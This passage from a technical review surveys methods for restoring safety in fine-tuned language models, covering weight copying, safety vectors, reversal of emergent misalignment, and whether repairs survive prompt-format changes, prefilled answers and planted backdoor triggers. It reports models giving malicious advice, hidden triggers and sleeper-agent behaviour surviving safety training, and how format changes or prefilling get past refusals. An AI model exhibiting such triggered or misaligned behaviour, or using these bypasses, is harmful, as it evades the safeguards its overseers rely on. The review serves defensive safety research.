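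How recovery is measured explains some of this. A model that starts at 0% cannot improve on its original rate, and a single harmful answer makes its recovery incomplete. Mistral started at 11.7%, so it could still answer 80 of the 700 questions harmfully and count as fully recovered. Judged by ASR after repair, the strongly aligned models did better. After damage with 1,500 harmful examples, the repaired Llama-2 models averaged 1.6%, compared with 6.9% for Mistral.

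Results on newer models fit the claim somewhat better. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B started at 5.8% and 8.1%, and returned to those rates or lower on every task. The paper describes all three models as restored to their original level, but Qwen2.5 32B started at 2.4% and finished between 4.3% and 5.1%. Its size could be the reason, since it was by far the largest of the three.

Comparing versions of one model with different amounts of safety training would help distinguish between these possibilities. Guo and colleagues had such versions, but repaired them with safety examples instead of copied weights. The versions with extra safety training started at 0% and returned to 0% after ten safety examples, so a perfect starting point does not by itself prevent full recovery.

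### What the methods require

All three methods need the original model's weights. The damaged model must also have the same architecture, because otherwise its weights have no counterparts to subtract or copy. In practice, it must also be derived from the original, because if the two models were trained separately from different starting weights, the weights at the same position in each network could serve different functions.

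A company that sells fine-tuning meets these conditions, and so does anyone who fine-tunes an open model. But as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the company may have no reliable way to test how well the model does the customer's task. It would then have to copy weights without knowing when to stop or whether to undo anything.

These methods also use more data than their descriptions suggest:

| Method | What it trains | Safety data | Task data |
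|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | An unsafe counterpart | 100 harmful examples | None |
| Subspace-oriented fusion (Yi and colleagues) | A mask | Pairs of safe and unsafe answers | None |
| Weight copying (Yang and colleagues) | Nothing | 256 harmful prompts without answers | A test set, plus 256 prompts for any rollback |

Producing RESTA's 100 examples took additional data. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Alpaca, asked it 550 harmful questions, and selected 100 that it had answered unsafely. A provider has to do this only once for each original model and type of fine-tuning, because it can then use the same safety vector for every customer.

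The weight-copying method uses 256 prompts, the same as the number of candidates from which Zhang and colleagues chose their single safety example. A much smaller number might have been enough in both cases. Yang and colleagues found that using 64 or 16 prompts made little difference to the final ASR, and the harmful direction from 16 prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the direction from 256. This makes sense because an average of similar measurements soon stops changing as more are added.

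The prompts have no answers, so nobody has to write or check refusals. In one comparison, copying weights also left a lower ASR than adding refusals to the training data. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on a task of detecting AI-written text, with 1,500 harmful examples in the training file. Across the five models, ASR averaged 3.1% after copying weights and 7.3% after mixing in an equal number of refusals. But mixing produced better detectors, with an average score of 96.8 compared with 93.1.

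Weight copying is also slower than the one-example repair. For a seven-billion-parameter model, copying took about 80 minutes, or 47 with a faster implementation, while the one-example repair took little more than a minute. Adding an existing safety vector takes seconds, but creating the vector requires training the unsafe counterpart first.

### Newer methods and independent tests

Work from 2026 mostly tries to make the edits more selective or to remove one of these requirements. *LSSF* (2026) keeps the safety vector but adds only its low-rank components (a limited number of its directions), and still needs an unsafe counterpart. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, described earlier, reverses a known attack that permanently disables a model's refusals by deleting the refusal direction from its weights.

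*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repairing a downloaded LoRA module when the user has neither its training data nor any safety data. The method converts the module's weights directly into those of a safer version in a single pass, although the conversion must first be learned. It worked on 12 of 14 modules from a public repository.

The narrower an edit is, the more it depends on correctly locating safety in the model's weights, as Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune*, a software library for running different repairs on the same models. They also cite evidence that the changes for safety and for capability cannot be cleanly separated, which would undermine any method that looks for a distinct set of safety weights.

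Seth and colleagues built the library because published results are hard to compare. Researchers typically test a new repair on their own damaged models, with their own judge and their own versions of rival methods. Two papers from 2026 illustrate the problem. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports that three repairs made after fine-tuning, including a safety-vector method called EnchTable, lowered ASR from 97.4% to between 5.4% and 15.3%. It also proposes SPF, which alters the fine-tuning itself. When Li and colleagues tested EnchTable and SPF for their TRACE paper, EnchTable failed in most cases, and SPF left an ASR of at least 80% in all 12.

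The TRACE experiments are nevertheless the strongest comparison of weight-restoration methods so far, covering two models and several kinds of damage. The researchers were promoting TRACE, and two of them had also worked on EnchTable, so the comparison is not fully independent. They compared two methods that add a scaled safety vector, RESTA and EnchTable, with two that suppress parts of the customer's update, SafeLoRA and SafeDelta. The table gives ASRs in percent after full fine-tuning on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples, converted from the paper's rates of safe answers. The mixed files combined 500 harmful examples with dialogue summaries, database queries or mathematics.

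| Model and repair | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | Mixed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none | 82 | 90 | 89 | 80–89 |
| RESTA | 1 | 85 | 92 | 79–87 |
| EnchTable | 0 | 84 | 90 | 78–86 |
| SafeLoRA | 82 | 92 | 77 | 7–17 |
| SafeDelta | 82 | 88 | 85 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 97 | 95 | 98 | 96–99 |
| RESTA | 90 | 97 | 97 | 50–96 |
| EnchTable | 90 | 79 | 96 | 56–95 |
| SafeLoRA | 96 | 47 | 62 | 1–32 |
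| SafeDelta | 56 | 85 | 79 | 0 |

Adding a safety vector repaired Llama after 100 harmful examples but did almost nothing after 500 or 1,000, and it never repaired Qwen properly. The formula predicts this when γ is too small for the damage. Li and colleagues argue that a fixed strength cannot suit customers who choose their own data, learning rate and number of passes. A larger γ might have lowered these ASRs, but with the loss of task performance that Yang and colleagues observed in their strengthened version.

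The two suppression methods show nearly the opposite pattern. They have little effect on models trained only on harmful examples but produce low ASRs on the mixed files. Suppressing most of the customer's update can easily produce a low ASR because it returns the model towards its original state. SafeDelta's near-perfect results on mixed files are therefore useful only if the model can still do its task. Li and colleagues did not test weight copying, so their results provide no equivalent check on the best results of Yang and colleagues.

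The damage researchers cause in experiments may also differ from the damage ordinary developers cause. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested RESTA on eight publicly available fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average safety score rose from 50.9 to 56.7 out of 100, a gain of 5.9 points before rounding, and general ability fell by half a point. SafetyLock, another repair method, improved safety by almost as much but lowered the average across all four of the paper's measures by 2.4 points. The paper's own method improved safety by 8.5 points. All three gains are small compared with the near-complete recoveries that researchers report on models they damaged themselves.

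## Reversing emergent misalignment with a few hundred good examples

Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning can make a model give malicious answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, because the training data contained no such behaviour. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that a security flaw implies a malicious author only when the user didn't request it.

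### The OpenAI experiment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then reversed it. They tested the model on 44 questions, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?". GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score was the percentage graded 4 or 5, meaning the answer showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

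The researchers took the model trained on 6,000 insecure examples and fine-tuned it again, on either secure code or correct health advice. Each repair took 35 weight updates with four examples per update, for a total of 140 examples, although the paper's text gives 120 and its summary table gives 200.

After the repair, the misalignment score was 0.1% with secure code, which the researchers attribute to a single ambiguous answer, and 0.5% with health advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues had found misaligned answers about 20% of the time in an unrepaired GPT-4o. That figure is only a rough guide to the starting point because it comes from different questions and a more lenient grader.

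Good data from an unrelated subject therefore worked almost as well, but the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original subject reverses more of the bad training, while other good data mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading. They also tested a wider range of misconduct. Every measure improved during the repair, but some had not returned to normal after 180 updates, five times as many as the main score took.

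### How this differs from restoring refusals

The test questions here are mostly harmless, but the model gives harmful answers to them. Asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The attack success rate (ASR), which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, would not necessarily detect this. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with emergent misalignment on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and found no strong sign of damage.

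Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on losing safety training either. Wang and colleagues repeated the bad fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

The repair data need not contain refusals. The one-example repair of refusals described earlier might have worked by teaching the model to give short, unhelpful answers, but secure code and health advice teach it to be helpful, so over-refusal is a less likely side effect. For the same reason, a good misalignment score is weak evidence that the model refuses harmful requests. Harmless examples weakened refusals in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, so health advice could improve a model's general conduct while making it more willing to answer harmful requests.

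### The persona account

Wang and colleagues use personas to explain both emergent misalignment and its reversal. A model trained on a very large body of text learns to write in the voices of many kinds of characters, including villains. Villains are more likely than helpful assistants to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the model's villain persona, which also makes the villain's other behaviour more likely.

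They looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's base version. They measured which features became more active after the bad fine-tuning, and tested 1,000 of them by steering:

steered activity = original activity + α × feature direction

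A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The most influential feature, which the researchers call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a character. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the damaged models.

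Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthens this feature. When the researchers strengthened it artificially in the original model, the training loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. Strengthening the toxic persona is therefore one way for a model to fit bad advice, whatever the subject. Weakening it should likewise help a damaged model fit good advice, which could explain why health advice repaired a model that insecure code had damaged.

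The feature's activity fell during the repair, along with the misalignment score. With health advice, however, it did not return to its original level.

This supports the idea that fine-tuning suppresses good behaviour without erasing it. A hundred or so answers about health could hardly teach a model how to answer questions about bank robbery or world government, so it must have kept its ability to answer them well. By the same reasoning, the model probably still has the villain persona after the repair, since it learned that persona before any fine-tuning. The fall in the feature's activity is only correlated with the repair, so it doesn't show that the repair depends on weakening the feature. Holding the feature at a high level during the repair would test this.

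Studies of open models support parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering single features raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions in a model before any bad fine-tuning, so they can't be a by-product of that fine-tuning.

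A larger model recovered less completely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model, lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% (a recovery fraction of 0.49) with another. Yet the steered models scored higher than the original model on a test of honesty, so dishonesty seems to account for only part of the misalignment.

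### Fast repair in an open model, and a complication

Steering has to continue for as long as the model is in use. Rao and colleagues instead tested whether further training could repair Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer, and fine-tuned the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. At regular intervals they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

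Misalignment dropped sharply within 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They report that after they matched the lengths, the apparent speed of the repair largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

This result comes from one model, but something similar might have helped the OpenAI repairs. Health advice looks nothing like code, so the change of format might have contributed to the repair with health advice. A change of format is a less likely explanation for the repair with secure code, because GPT-4o wrote both the secure and the insecure answers to the same requests.

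### Mixing good data into the bad

A provider could also add good data during the narrow training. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four sets of 5,400 bad answers. To each set they added about 270 examples (5%) from a general collection of harmless requests and answers.

They either chose the good examples at random or ranked them by how much a misaligned model struggled with them:

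score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L is the average loss per token of the answer, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. If an answer has a loss of 0.5 under the aligned model and 0.8 under the misaligned ones, its score is about 0.6. The misaligned models were trained on the other three subjects, so the ranking did not require knowing the customer's data in advance.

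Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals. Including them made more answers incoherent, so the researchers removed them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first on general questions and then on questions about the subject of the bad data. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Bad data | General, no good data | General, random good data | General, selected good data | Same subject, no good data | Same subject, selected good data |
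|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 18.2 |

The selected examples removed an average of 94% of the general misalignment, and random ones about 87%. Neither removed the narrow fault. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a defence that lets customers teach a model unusual behaviour. But a model trained on bad medical advice still gives it, and the good data only makes the model behave well elsewhere.

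Good data may not always be necessary. In one example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), stopping insecure-code training at step 8 of 40 preserved performance on the coding task without causing general misalignment.

Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero, which is a reason to distrust a zero score after training on mixed data.

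### Misconduct that returns with the old subject

Dubiński and colleagues looked for hidden misalignment by making the test questions resemble the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and good chat data, either mixed together or one after the other. The chat data was ordinary requests answered by GPT-4.1. They trained at least three models for each condition and asked each model eight harmless questions, with and without a system prompt telling it to write its answer as a Python string. Each model gave 100 answers per question. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

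| Model and training | Ordinary questions | With the Python prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Near 0 | 0.41 |

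Mixing good examples with the bad ones mostly hid the misalignment. Requests for code always had bad answers and chat requests always had good ones, so the model could fit both by behaving differently in each context. BackdoorAlign deliberately relies on the same kind of context-dependent behavior when it adds a secret prefix to its safety examples. In these mixtures, the coding format unintentionally works like that prefix.

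The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

Training on good data afterwards worked far better than mixing. A rate of 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, and the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so the repair removed nearly all of the misconduct, even with the cue, but not all of it. The rate fell as the amount of good data grew, so a repair with only a few hundred examples would probably leave more misconduct. GPT-4.1 and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, and DeepSeek still showed some misconduct with the cue after about 43,000 good examples.

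Safety training may leave more misalignment in place when the misalignment arose from more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models became misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks rather than just answering questions.

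A tester who doesn't know what the bad data contained is unlikely to guess the right cue. A provider that has kept the customer's file has a better chance, because it can write test questions that match the file's format and subjects.

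## Whether the repair survives a change of prompt or a hidden trigger

After a repair, GPT-4o could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt looked like the coding data it was trained on earlier. Repaired refusals might have a similar weakness, but most studies test them only with plain requests in the model's usual format, not with other formats or with answers already begun for the model.

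### Three prompt formats

A chat model receives a conversation as one string of text. A chat template produces this string by adding markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and often a system prompt. Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the template or write a new one.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, studied how much a repair depends on the prompt format. They damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it by fine-tuning them with LoRA on task examples mixed with 1,500 harmful ones, then repaired them with five methods. They used three formats: the model's native chat template, a bare format with minimal text around the request, and a custom format of the kind an attacker might invent. The format could differ between the damage, the repair and the test. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged the answers to 700 harmful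 requests.

### One teacher for refusals and another for the task

The researchers' own method, ROPD, is a form of distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to each possible next token. The student starts as a copy of the damaged model. It learns from the original model on harmful requests, because the original refuses them, and from the damaged model on task examples, because the damaged model has learned the task. Both teachers' weights stay fixed.

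At each token, training minimises

Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v)) + q_rest log(q_rest / p_rest)

Here q(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. The sum covers the teacher's most likely tokens (50 in the reported settings), and q_rest and p_rest are the combined probabilities of all other tokens.

Suppose the original model begins its answer to a harmful request with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time, while the student begins with "I" 10% of the time and "Sure" 85% of the time. The remaining 5% is the same for both, so the loss is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.85), or about 1.8. Moving probability from "Sure" to "I" lowers the loss. On task examples, the student and its teacher start out identical, so the loss starts at zero and rises only if learning to refuse changes the student's predictions on those examples.

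When the researchers removed the task teacher and its data, the ASR barely changed, rising from 20.1% to 23.0%, but accuracy on database queries fell from 60.7% to 56.3%. This fits the method's design, in which the task teacher is meant to preserve task accuracy rather than lower the ASR. The published algorithm doesn't quite match the method's name, because in on-policy distillation the student normally writes the text that the teacher scores, and the algorithm has no such step.

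Of the four rival methods, RESTA adds a safety vector, SSRD corrects the model's internal representations, and rollback, which is Guo, Ma and colleagues' name for Yang and colleagues' method, copies weights. The fourth, Soft-SFT, uses the token-weighted objective of Qi, Panda and colleagues, who used it to protect a safe model during fine-tuning and did not test it for repairing a damaged one.

### Does a bare prompt undo the repair?

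The main test used a Llama-2 model that had been both damaged and repaired in the native format, with database queries as the task. The table gives the repaired model's ASR in each format, in percent. The last two columns subtract the original model's ASR in the same format.

| Model | Native | Bare | Custom | Excess, native | Excess, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7 | 18.6 | 0.9 | – | – |
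| ROPD | 2.4 | 19.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| SSRD | 3.1 | 22.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| RESTA | 6.3 | 24.1 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Soft-SFT | 6.3 | 36.4 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| Rollback | 30.9 | 42.3 | 2.3 | 29.2 | 23.7 |

Every repaired model became less safe in the bare format. Guo, Ma and colleagues conclude that current repairs depend on the prompt and make no durable change to the weights. But the weakness may come from the original model, which also answered 18.6% of the requests harmfully in the bare format before it was damaged (first row of the table). A repair that restored the original model exactly would restore this weakness too.

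ROPD was almost as successful in the bare format as in the native one, relative to the original model. Its ASR was 1.1 points above the original's, a difference of about eight requests out of 700. The gap between RESTA and the original also hardly changed between formats. Rollback had the highest ASR in the bare format, but it was even further from the original in the native format, so the repair had failed even without a change of prompt. Only soft-SFT clearly fits the researchers' conclusion, because it looked as good as RESTA in the native format but far worse in the bare one.

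A new prompt does not always weaken a repair. All five repaired models had a lower attack success rate with the custom prompt format than with the native one.

Subtracting the original model's ASR is a crude adjustment. A recovery fraction would be better, but it requires the damaged model's ASR in the bare format, which the researchers don't give for this experiment. They give all the figures needed to calculate it for a model they damaged and repaired in the bare format. ROPD lowered that model's ASR from 62.7% to 20.1% in the bare format and from 26.6% to 2.4% in the native format, which the repair had not used. The recovery fraction is 0.97 in both formats, so this repair survived a change of prompt.

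The 30.9% result for rollback also conflicts with earlier evidence. Yang and colleagues damaged Llama-2 models with the same number of harmful examples, and their repaired models had an average ASR of 1.6%. Guo, Ma and colleagues say they kept each method's published settings, but the judges and fine-tuning differed between the two studies, so 30.9% may not reflect what the method can do.

### Original models depend on the format too

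Guo, Ma and colleagues chose the original model as a teacher partly because they expected it to refuse similarly across prompt formats, but their measurements contradict this. The original Qwen model's attack success rate (ASR) was 9.3% in the native format and 29.6% in the bare one. The original Gemma model's was 2.4% in the native format and 49.9% in the custom one, so an attacker using the custom format could get harmful answers to about half of the requests without damaging the model.

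In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in smaller models. They tested undamaged models on HarmBench's harmful requests. Without the chat template, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 12.2% to 35.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 11.6% to 17.8% for Gemma-2-2B and from 17.7% to 33.9% for Qwen2.5-3B. Removing only the markers that identify the speakers raised the Qwen model's ASR to 48.8%.

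The same experiments suggest that fine-tuning often does the most damage in the format of its training data. Budathoki and colleagues trained the small models on harmless instructions, with larger models as teachers. When they left the chat template out of the training data, Gemma seemed almost undamaged in its chat format, where its ASR on HarmBench was 2.7 points above the original model's, but without the template it was 17.1 points above. Five of the six comparisons, across three models and two sets of harmful requests, followed this pattern. The exception was Llama on HarmBench, where the damage appeared only in the chat format.

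The ASR of the Llama-2 model damaged in the bare format was 44 points above the original model's in that format and 25 points above it in the native chat format. Testing only in the usual chat format can therefore underestimate the damage. A provider should also test a repaired model in the format of the customer's file and compare the result with the original model's in the same format.

### When the repair uses a different format

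Stronger evidence that repairs depend on the prompt comes from models repaired in a different format from the one used to damage them. Guo, Ma and colleagues damaged Llama-2 in the native format, raising its ASR in that format to 62.1%, then repaired it with ROPD in either the native or the bare format. They varied the amount of repair data and always tested in the native format.

| Task examples | Harmful requests | Total | ASR after native repair (%) | ASR after bare repair (%) |
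|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 512 | 17.6 | 41.6 |
| 1,250 | 250 | 1,500 | 2.4 | 35.6 |
| 2,500 | 750 | 3,250 | 9.3 | 32.9 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 6,500 | 1.8 | 26.0 |

With 6,500 examples, the native repair was essentially complete, while the bare repair had a recovery fraction of only 0.60. The bare repair improved slowly with more data, and even with the largest amount it left a higher ASR than the smallest native repair.

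A company that sells fine-tuning can avoid this problem because it usually applies the template itself, but someone who downloads a damaged model may not know which format the training used. The researchers recommend repairing in the native format, but their main comparison doesn't show that this always works, because it tests each repaired model only in the format used for the repair. For example, after Llama-2 was damaged in the custom format and repaired with ROPD in the native format, its ASR was 2.3% in the native format. The comparison doesn't measure its ASR in the custom format, which the attacker would use.

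### Why the doses are so much larger than one example

Guo, Ma and colleagues interpret the native repairs as showing a threshold. The ASR fell from 17.6% to 2.4% when the total rose from 512 to 1,500 examples. But that step added about 1,000 task examples and no safety data, and the number of harmful requests fell slightly, from 256 to 250. The larger set may have allowed more weight updates, or the difference may be partly chance. The next row of the table supports chance, because three times as many harmful requests left a higher ASR of 9.3%, or about 48 more harmful answers out of 700. If the same repair can vary this much between runs, one result per dose isn't enough to locate a threshold.

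The results also can't show that a repair needs hundreds of safety examples, because the smallest number tested was 250. The researchers list SSRD as using 50 examples, and in the matched native test its attack success rate was within one percentage point of ROPD's.

The one-example repair gives the model an easier task than ROPD does. Zhang and colleagues taught a model one short refusal that it could repeat for almost any harmful request, while ROPD's student has to match two teachers across many examples. Zhang and colleagues also made ten passes through their data, compared with two in the settings that Guo, Ma and colleagues report for ROPD.

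The damage was probably also harder to repair, because Guo, Ma and colleagues used 1,500 harmful examples, more than Zhang and colleagues used in any of their open-model experiments. Guo, Ma and colleagues did not include the one-example repair in their comparison, but it might have failed here, as it did when Li and colleagues re-tested it after 1,000 harmful examples.

### When someone else begins the answer

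Qi, Panda and colleagues bypassed Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals by supplying the first words of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling. A repair that only made the model more likely to begin with "Sorry" would do little to prevent this attack.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, tried to make a repair reach further into the answer. They first used LoRA to fine-tune safe models on the harmless Dolly instructions, which weakened their refusals. The repair had two stages:

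1. They trained the damaged model to match the original's probabilities on mathematics problems, which brought the two models closer together generally.
2. They trained it on harmful requests and answers, with a penalty on tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the safety-trained original did. At each position in an answer, the penalty applied to the 100 tokens with the largest differences.

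In the second stage, the model also learned from an artificial teacher, whose score for each token was

teacher = 1.2 × original − 0.2 × base

If the original model scores a token 2 and the base model scores it 7, the teacher's score is 2.4 − 1.4, or 1. The teacher therefore amplifies what safety training changed throughout the answer, not just in the opening words.

On plain requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.4% to 25.5%. The repair lowered it to 1.0%. The table compares this repair with three methods for limiting the damage during fine-tuning. Human evaluators judged the answers.

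| Version | ASR, plain requests (%) | ASR, prefilled answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 47.4 |
| Vaccine | 21.3 | 71.9 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1 | 69.3 |
| SafeLoRA | 11.0 | 73.4 |
| Repair by Bach and colleagues | 1.0 | 44.5 |

SaLoRA shows that testing only plain requests can miss much of a model's loss of safety. Before repair, its model was about seven points less safe than the original on plain requests and 22 points less safe on prefilled answers. The repaired model was slightly safer than the original on both tests.

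It is not entirely clear how long the prefilled answers in the second column were. Elsewhere, Bach and colleagues found that the original Llama model gave harmful answers 47.5% of the time when prefilled with the first four tokens of a harmful opening, and 90.1% when prefilled with a complete opening. The 47.4% in the table is so close to the first figure that the comparison almost certainly used four tokens, although the description of the main experiments specifies complete openings. If the repaired model did face complete openings, the repair worked better than the table suggests.

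Matching the original is a low standard here, because the repaired model still gave harmful answers to almost half of the prefilled requests. The second stage can do better. When Bach and colleagues applied their method to an undamaged Llama model, its ASR with complete openings fell from 90.1% to 14.8%. The damaged model ended at 44.5% after similar training, probably on an easier test. Fine-tuning may therefore have left a weakness that doesn't show up in a comparison with the original, although the repair's extra first stage could also explain part of the difference.

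This is a much larger repair than training on one refusal. It used 330 harmful requests with answers and 5,000 mathematics problems, made 15 passes in the second stage, and required the base model as well as the original. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing their one-example repair with prefilled answers. Their closest experiment used models that had learned to refuse first and then answer anyway. The repair worked well there, but those models wrote their own openings and so could change them, which is not possible in a prefilling attack.

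### Triggers planted during fine-tuning

After a repair, an attacker can get around refusals by changing the format or by writing the beginning of the model's answer. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data can also plant a backdoor in advance that makes the model comply with harmful requests only when a trigger is present. A provider that doesn't know the trigger might find nothing to repair.

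Zhang and colleagues planted triggers in three models using 100 harmful examples with the trigger and other examples without it. They then applied the one-example repair and tested the models with and without the trigger. All figures are ASRs in percent.

| Model | Original | Damaged, no trigger | Damaged, trigger | Repaired, no trigger | Repaired, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 12.4 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
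| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6 | 45.5 | 82.4 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 58.2 | 92.7 | 9.1 | 10.6 |

The published repair example does not contain a trigger, yet the repair lowered the ASR with the trigger below the original model's rate in every case. After the repair, the trigger still raised the ASR by 2.7 points for Mistral and 1.5 for Qwen. These differences amount to about nine and five requests out of 330 and could be due to chance.

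Only the Llama model was a convincing test of a hidden trigger, though. The damaged Mistral and Qwen models gave harmful answers to about half of the requests without the trigger, so any ordinary safety test would have exposed them. The repair may have removed their triggered behaviour simply by restoring refusals in general.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then misbehave, for example by writing code with security flaws. This behaviour persisted through safety training, most strongly in the largest models.

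This behaviour could persist because ordinary safety training uses prompts that lack the trigger. If a model already behaves well on those prompts, there is little to correct, and nothing in the data penalises what the model does when the trigger is present. By the same reasoning, the Llama model's triggered behaviour should have survived at least in part, since the model already refused most requests without the trigger.

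The planted behaviour may not have survived because 100 triggered examples had planted it only weakly. It may also have been removed because the repair trained the model towards one particular refusal. Even if a model already refuses, this training changes its weights to make that exact wording more likely, and the change could extend to prompts with the trigger. The repair also opposed the planted behaviour directly, because both concerned harmful requests. A refusal to bypass security checks is much less obviously related to hidden flaws in code that a user has legitimately requested.

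The finding about size goes against the hope that larger models are easier to repair. But it concerns behaviour that researchers planted to test whether it would persist, so it doesn't show that larger models need more data to recover ordinary refusals. Zhang and colleagues don't contradict the finding, because they tested triggers only in models of seven or eight billion parameters. The larger Llama-2 models they repaired had been damaged with 100 ordinary harmful examples.

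A defence can also create a trigger by accident. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers matched Hitler's biography. All 90 included the same unusual formatting instruction. When the researchers asked the model its name with that instruction, the answer was Hitler 31% of the time.

They then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This was meant to explain the odd answers so that the model would not adopt the persona more generally. With no system prompt at test time, most of the new models claimed to be Hitler no more than 1% of the time, even with the formatting instruction. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial with a prompt that had the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters",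 which a search limited to prompts that ask for bad behaviour would have missed.

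## Whether the repair survives further fine-tuning

Unlike a new prompt or a trigger, further fine-tuning changes a repaired model's weights, whether it comes from a customer with a new file or from someone who downloads the model. Two groups have repeatedly damaged and repaired the same models, and both found that the damage was less severe in later rounds, but neither measured how much harmful data it takes to break a repaired model.

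### Comparing answers instead of copying them

Most of the repairs described so far train a model to imitate written refusals. Preference training, of which DPO is the commonest version, instead trains it to favour one answer to a request over another. DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(p(safe) / p_ref(safe)) − log(p(unsafe) / p_ref(unsafe))])

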